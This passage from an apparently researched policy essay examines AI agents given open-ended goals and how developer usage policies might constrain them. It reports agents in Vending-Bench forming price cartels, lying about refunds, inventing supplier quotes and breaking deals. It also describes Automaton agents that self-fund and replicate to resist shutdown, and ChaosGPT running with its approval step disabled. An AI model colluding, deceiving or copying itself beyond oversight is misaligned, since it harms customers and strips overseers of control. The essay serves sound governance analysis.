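Andon Labs also tests agents in simulation. In the original test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent ran a vending machine by directing a second agent, which stood in for a human worker and could stock the machine and collect the cash. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and includes adversarial suppliers. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the agent is told to maximise the bank balance at the end of that year. In a version called the Arena, several models run competing machines in the same place.

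The agents often fixed prices. Futurism describes a Claude agent that organised a cartel and raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the practices of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview included forming cartels, lying about refunds and using supplies to control a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and no longer engaged in the other practices.

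The improvement didn't carry over to the next model. In June 2026 Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 had told a supplier about a lower quote that didn't exist. It had also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

In the latest results, from late July, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on one busy San Francisco street. All three agents were paying $1.50 a bottle, and Sol began by proposing that nobody sell for less than $2.15, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026). When the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to undercut them both.

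TechFeed, a Japanese site relaying TechCrunch, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 went into wholesale without being told to. It offered a competitor bulk discounts on condition that it follow Opus 5's retail prices, and it ignored complaints that deserved refunds. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

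The offence in price fixing is making the agreement, and customers get cheaper drinks when an agent breaks it. The number of broken agreements is therefore a poor guide to what a usage policy would have to punish. Here, Sol proposed the price-fixing agreement but broke only two agreements.

An agent can also win without cheating. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in the comparison, but he was citing Andon Labs' results.

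It's uncertain how much of this conduct would carry over to a real shop. Five days before the July results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 showed the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings could be right, because an audit and a contest scored in dollars put a model under different pressures. A model might also cheat in what it takes to be a game but behave honestly in a real business. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has established that models can tell a game from a real business as reliably as people can.

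The simulated year ends, so these agents are not open-ended maximisers. Despite this deadline, they behaved far worse than the agent running the office shop, which had none. An agent can therefore do most of the things people fear from an unlimited goal while pursuing a limited one, though the comparison can't show that deadlines don't help, because the models and the competition also differed.

### An agent that has to pay its own bills

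Conway Research's *Automaton* is open-source software that a developer known as Sigil launched in February 2026. When a user first runs it, the software creates a cryptocurrency wallet, obtains an API key and starts carrying out a "genesis prompt" that the user wrote. The agent pays for its computing from the wallet. As the balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. If it does well, it can rent another server, fund a new wallet and start a copy of itself there.

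Unlike an agent told to maximise, one that only has to stay solvent has no strict need to earn more today once it has covered today's costs. But its costs never end, so its task doesn't either, and it can spend any surplus on copies that have their own costs.

Automaton also has three fixed laws. The agent must never harm or defraud anyone, must earn its money through honest work, and must never deceive. The first law overrides the agent's survival. The software stops the agent from editing these laws but doesn't guarantee that the model obeys them. An agent that did obey them would behave better than most of those in Vending-Bench.

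*Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course* (Nancy, 2026) reported more than 18,000 registered agents within days of the launch. That figure doesn't show how many earned anything. *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real* (vmxd) describes a user who ran what appears to be the same software for 14 days. The agent completed 276 goals, many of them sales proposals for imaginary customers, spent $39.26 on model calls and earned nothing. This is a second-hand account of a single run, but it is the most detailed one available of such an agent's finances.

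Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out the condition that a self-funding agent has to meet:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, and the costs are model calls, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. In the 14-day run, model calls cost $2.80 a day. One small sale every day or two would have covered them, but the agent had no customers.

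Qu and colleagues also mention an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They cite a model that costs roughly $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week, which would leave the blogging agent $32 for everything else. An agent in that position has a reason to publish more and worse posts, and at some point Anthropic's rule against spam would apply. Qu and colleagues worry that agents under this kind of pressure will turn to illegal work if it pays better, but they don't document one that did. The nearest thing to evidence is the Vending-Bench results, which come from a simulation.

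Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected to Automaton within a day or so of its launch. ForkLog quotes him as writing that a longer "feedback distance" between people and AI is bad for the world, and that today it mostly produces slop. COAI Research's *Position* treats the project as a step towards people gradually losing control. Nancy reports that Buterin also made a point that matters more for enforcement, which is that agents like these still mostly depend on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and those companies can stop supplying them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly argues that a wallet automates an agent's payments, but whoever runs its servers or models can still shut it down.

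### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT with Auto-GPT, an open-source scaffold that called OpenAI's models. The user gave it five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. Auto-GPT normally asked for approval between steps, but the user turned that off. The agent searched for the most destructive weapons, identified the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb, and posted about it on Twitter. It also tried to recruit a second agent, which declined to help. Twitter later suspended ChaosGPT's account.

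Under its present policy, OpenAI could ban this user for the prompt alone. The policy prohibits violence, destroying other people's property and manipulating people, which covers three of the five goals. The other two, global dominance and immortality, break no rule. A soft drinks company could tell its marketing agent to pursue global dominance, and many respectable laboratories study ageing.

If the user had deleted the three forbidden goals and left an agent seeking power without limit, OpenAI would have had to wait until the agent did something wrong before acting.

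### Where each one breaks a rule

The table applies the late 2026 policies to each configuration and treats the simulated shop as if it were a real one.

| Configuration | Instruction or later act? | What the developer would see | Penalty that fits | What the customer could do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop | Later act: the job offer and the onion contract | Both sides of each negotiation | A warning | Forbid hiring and contracts in the prompt, then carry on |
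| Vending-Bench shop, if real | Later act: the price agreement and the lies | The agent's emails, and sometimes its reasons for sending them | Suspension until the owner explains, termination if the owner knew | Move the shop to another model |
| Automaton | Neither, unless Conway sells model access without permission | The agent's balance and survival tier, possibly under Conway's account | Questions to Conway, then a limit or termination | Switch every agent to another developer's model |
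| ChaosGPT | The instruction | All five goals, repeated in every call | A ban | Open another account or run a downloaded model |

Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, so the general ban on illegal activity covers the agreement about bottled water. Other conduct in the simulation is harder to classify. US federal courts judge agreements on minimum resale prices case by case, while EU law generally forbids them. If a real shop made Opus 5's wholesale offer, the offer might break Anthropic's policy in Paris but not in Denver. The invented quote is a lie, but such bluffs are common in negotiations, and few reviewers would close an account over one.

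A developer such as Anthropic would see this misconduct unusually clearly because its model writes the agent's emails, which can include something like Sol's proposal to fix the price at $2.15. It would have no such record if a human manager arranged a cartel in person.

### Rules that might apply sooner

Some clauses written for other purposes, such as Anthropic's ban on automated account creation, could stop one of these agents before its goal led to any harm. The ban falls under the heading "Do Not Abuse Our Platform", so it probably covers only accounts with Anthropic. It would apply to an agent that opened Claude accounts by itself, whatever the agent wanted them for. It probably doesn't apply to Automaton, which gets its API key without human help by signing in with its wallet, because that key is for Conway's service.

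The rules on reselling access are more promising. On its project page, Conway offers agents Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 with "no human account setup required". Anthropic bans unauthorised resale and OpenAI now requires its approval for such platforms, but the page doesn't mention permission from either company. If Conway has none, both could cut it off without having to judge self-funding agents. If it has permission, these rules don't help.

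Anthropic's rule on supported regions could also apply, because Conway may not know which country a wallet's owner lives in.

Conway's place in the chain also affects how well agents can survive by copying themselves. Qu and colleagues argue that such agents become hard to remove once they make new copies faster than anyone can take the old ones down. That is true of servers, since an agent can rent space from several companies. But an unverified post on the website of the crypto exchange OKX describes a Conway server that holds all the keys to the models and passes on the agents' requests. If the post is right, OpenAI would see 18,000 agents on 18,000 servers as one customer, and closing that account would cut them all off from its models, including those doing honest work.

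The $10 job offer would break both companies' human review rules for employment, because nobody reviewed it until another employee objected. The question now extends beyond an office fridge, since Andon Labs has an AI-run shop with human employees. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a website where agents can pay people to do physical errands. It's unclear whether paying a stranger $15 to photograph a shop window counts as hiring under either policy.

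None of these rules depends on the agent's goal. For example, a shop in Ohio with its own paid Claude account and no employees would comply with all of them even if it told its agent to make as much money as possible.

### No known ban for an unlimited goal

No developer appears to have closed an account because an agent's goal had no limit. Neither the threat reports nor the publicly known suspensions of API customers include such a case. The OpenClaw dispute comes closest, because it involved agents running for very long periods, but Anthropic objected to their cost. ChaosGPT lost its Twitter account, but there is no public sign that OpenAI banned its creator.

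Anthropic doesn't give reasons for most of its bans, so it may have privately banned a customer for telling an agent to maximise without limit. This is unlikely, because a reviewer would have had to describe the goal as some other violation.

### Signals of an unlimited goal

A developer looking for such agents would have to rely on signs in the traffic, and the obvious signs are all common in ordinary businesses too.

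| Signal | Whether the developer can see it | Ordinary businesses that show it |
|---|---|---|
| "As much as possible" in the prompt | Yes | Sales teams, advertisers, investment funds |
| Long run time | Roughly, since separate calls are hard to link | Server monitoring, overnight customer service |
| High spending | Only spending on the model | Any large customer |
| Self-funding | Only if the prompt or a tool result mentions it | Any firm that pays its bills out of sales |
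| No human replies | Only in what reaches the model | Invoice processing, translation of large archives |

The wording of the goal is the easiest sign to spot and to remove. A customer who learned that "maximise" attracted attention could write "keep improving the balance" and get the same behaviour. The word is also a poor predictor of harm. *I deployed an AI agent to chase a $5,000 bounty* describes an agent with no guardrails that was told to maximise its leaderboard rank. In 17 hours it entered 22 competitions, won none and lost 194 of its 200 credits.

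Agents also do badly on long runs without a person. The agents Claudius and Seymour Cash once exchanged messages for almost 13 hours while the staff slept, congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence". The main harm was presumably the computing cost to Anthropic.

Self-funding would be the most useful signal, because few ordinary customers have an agent that stops working when its own wallet is empty. Each time an Automaton agent acts, the software gives the model its credit balance and survival tier, so a developer could detect self-funding by searching for those terms. The search would fail if somebody renamed the terms, or hid the arrangement by keeping the balance in the scaffold and not showing it to the model.

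Combining the signals would reduce false flags. A prompt asking for as much revenue as possible is ordinary, but one that also mentions the agent's own wallet, its survival and the cost of starting copies is rare. Even then, the customer would not have broken any rule, so the sensible response would be a single email asking who can switch the agent off. Anthropic can already ask customers how they use Claude.

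Researchers' traffic would trigger many of the same flags. Andon Labs' traffic is full of price-fixing, so a classifier trained to find cartels would flag it first. OpenAI's policy bans "unsolicited safety testing", which could be read to cover Vending-Bench, although the policy also allows model evaluation and benchmarking. Altman's public use of the results suggests that OpenAI doesn't mind.

### A clause on unlimited goals

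The most direct proposal is a clause that forbids running an agent with no target, budget or end date. It would give reviewers a rule to cite before any harm occurs and make customers think about how much is enough. A developer could also use it against an agent like the trimmed-down ChaosGPT, which seeks power but hasn't yet broken another rule.

The clause would fit the known cases badly, though. It would cover the office shop, which did little harm, and probably Automaton, but it would miss the simulated shops that formed cartels, because their year ends on a fixed day. ChaosGPT, as it actually ran, already broke other clauses.

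The other serious objection is that the clause is vague. A customer could comply by telling an agent to earn a trillion dollars by 2099. To prevent this, the developer would have to judge whether each target was reasonable, which means telling thousands of businesses how ambitious to be. If the clause covered only agents that "seek power", a reviewer would have to decide whether a firm buying out its competitors was seeking power.

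The clause would make more sense as a duty than as a ban. The policy could let customers set any goal and require them to say, if asked, what would make them stop the agent. A shop owner might answer that she'd stop it if it lost $2,000 or if a customer complained of fraud.

### Required budgets and end dates

A budget limits the damage an agent can do with money, whatever its goal. It is also definite enough for a firm to check, unlike a rule about how ambitious an agent may be. Many firms already set one, and OpenAI requires users of its own agents to set "appropriate limits", which could be read to include a budget.

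The rule would have to specify what it limits. Suppose a shop starts with $500, spends all of it on stock every two weeks and earns it back in sales. It never risks more than $500 of its owner's money, but it buys $13,000 worth of goods over a year. A cap on total spending would close a healthy shop in its first month. A cap on losses would let the shop grow without limit, which the owner wants but a rule against unlimited goals is meant to prevent.

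Project Vend also suggests that an agent limited in one kind of spending may lose the money in another way, even if it isn't trying to evade the limit. Anthropic added the chief executive partly to stop Claudius from giving money away, and discounts did fall by about 80%. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale.

End dates could make some conduct worse. An agent scored on its balance on 31 December has no use for customers' goodwill on 1 January, so it can gain by refusing refunds in the last weeks, whereas an owner who hopes to be in business for ten years has a reason to pay them. Nobody has shown that this explains the refused refunds in Vending-Bench, but it would be easy to test by running the same simulation without telling the agents when it ends.

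The developer could enforce a form of end date on its own by making API keys expire after, say, 90 days unless a person logged in to renew them. An agent whose owner had lost interest or died would then stop without anyone having to find it. But firms that forgot to renew would also lose service. A hospital's night-time messaging could fail because the person responsible was on holiday, so the developer would need to send warnings well in advance and exempt critical services. The rule also wouldn't stop an agent that had its own login and could renew the key.

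### A named person who can stop the agent

Extending Anthropic's rule for dangerous equipment to software agents would mean giving the developer the name of a person who could halt the agent's loop and cancel its logins. The cases support this proposal more than the others. In the office shop, people stopped the job offer and the onion contract. A budget or an end date would not have stopped either one, and the onion contract was worth only $260.

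The rule would also separate the cases sensibly. The office shop passes because Anthropic's staff could stop it, and the Ohio shop passes if its owner knows how to end the program. Automaton fails as its makers advertise it, with "no human operator required". Its command-line tool lets the creator check the agent's status, read its logs and send it money, and the project page lists no command for stopping it. A creator who runs the first agent on his own computer can still end the program, but a copy that pays for its own server is harder to stop, so the named person would have to be able to stop the copies too.

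A developer can't see the customer's code, but it could test this duty by asking the named person to pause the agent and checking whether the API calls stop within an hour. The test would interrupt the customer's business, so the developer might run it when the customer first registers the agent and again only if the account is flagged. The customer could cheat by sending the calls to another company's model during the test.

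A strict rule that someone must watch the agent would exclude much of what makes agents useful, and a small firm can't have someone awake all night. Requiring only that someone be able to stop the agent is less demanding. This wouldn't prevent an overnight disaster, but someone could end it in the morning. Stopping the agent wouldn't recall the emails it had already sent.

The rule does nothing about an agent whose creator has disappeared. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could address this case by requiring agents to carry insurance or post a bond, and that courts could seize an agent's funds. But they point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the underlying system, so a court might find the money and be unable to take it. A deposit that the customer pays to the developer in advance would avoid this problem, but it would exclude people who can't afford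 one.

### Identifiers for agents

In 2024 the AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving agents identifiers, so that anyone dealing with an agent could tell what it was and trace it to someone responsible. An API call could include a short code for the agent, another for the person who can stop it and, if the agent is a copy, the code of the agent that started it.

Identifiers would help developers link separate API calls. Anthropic currently can't tell whether an account that is busy all year has one agent running for a year or 400 agents running for a day each. An identifier in every call would let it tell the difference. It could also see that one agent had started 30 others, and ask why.

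Each Automaton agent already registers on a public blockchain, where other agents can find it and verify its identity. But its wallet identifies it, and a wallet need not be linked to any person. A useful identifier would have to point to someone the developer had checked.

Privacy is the strongest objection. If an agent carried the same code everywhere, the shops, banks and websites it visited could combine their records and learn a great deal about its owner. The owner could use a different code with each company, and only the model's developer could link them. That protects the owner from the companies but gives the developer a list of all its customers' agents and who runs them, which courts could demand and hackers could steal.

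Dishonest customers could also leave the code out or copy somebody else's. The developer could make this inconvenient by limiting agents without a valid code, for example by withholding the computer use tool. This would be a modest penalty for fraudsters, who might not need the tool, and honest customers could avoid it by adding a few lines to their software.

### Customers who would leave

All these proposals depend on the customer staying. If Anthropic alone required end dates, a customer who disliked them could move to OpenAI or Google in a day. Conway's list of models includes Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download, so an automaton needn't use a company with such rules. The company that the customer left would lose the revenue and could no longer monitor the agent.

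This risk grows with the burden a rule puts on customers. Naming a person who can stop an agent takes five minutes, and few businesses would rewrite their software to avoid it. Expiring keys and spending caps can break a service, so they would drive away more customers, including many who run their agents carefully. A developer acting alone should probably begin with the rules that are easy to follow and leave the disruptive ones until its competitors agree to them or a law requires them.

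Qu and colleagues argue that control by companies and governments would make self-sustaining agents rarer without eliminating them, and they offer this as a reason not to rely on such control. But a rule that made unattended agents rarer would still be worth having. They reply that even a few agents could do serious damage if they could copy themselves and nobody could easily shut them down. That is a good argument for laws that also cover companies that rent out servers, because a usage policy can't bind an agent that runs a downloaded model.

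Wei Dai, a research partner at the crypto investment firm 1kx, thinks it is futile to try to persuade people not to build such agents. Nancy quotes him as arguing that it would be better to shape the platforms the agents run on. OpenAI could do this through its approval rule for intermediaries. It could approve a platform like Conway on condition that the platform collect, for every agent, the name of a person who could stop it. One agreement could then cover thousands of agents whose owners will never read OpenAI's usage policy. Conway could refuse and offer only models from companies that don't set this condition, but its agents would then lose access to GPT models, which their owners might notice.
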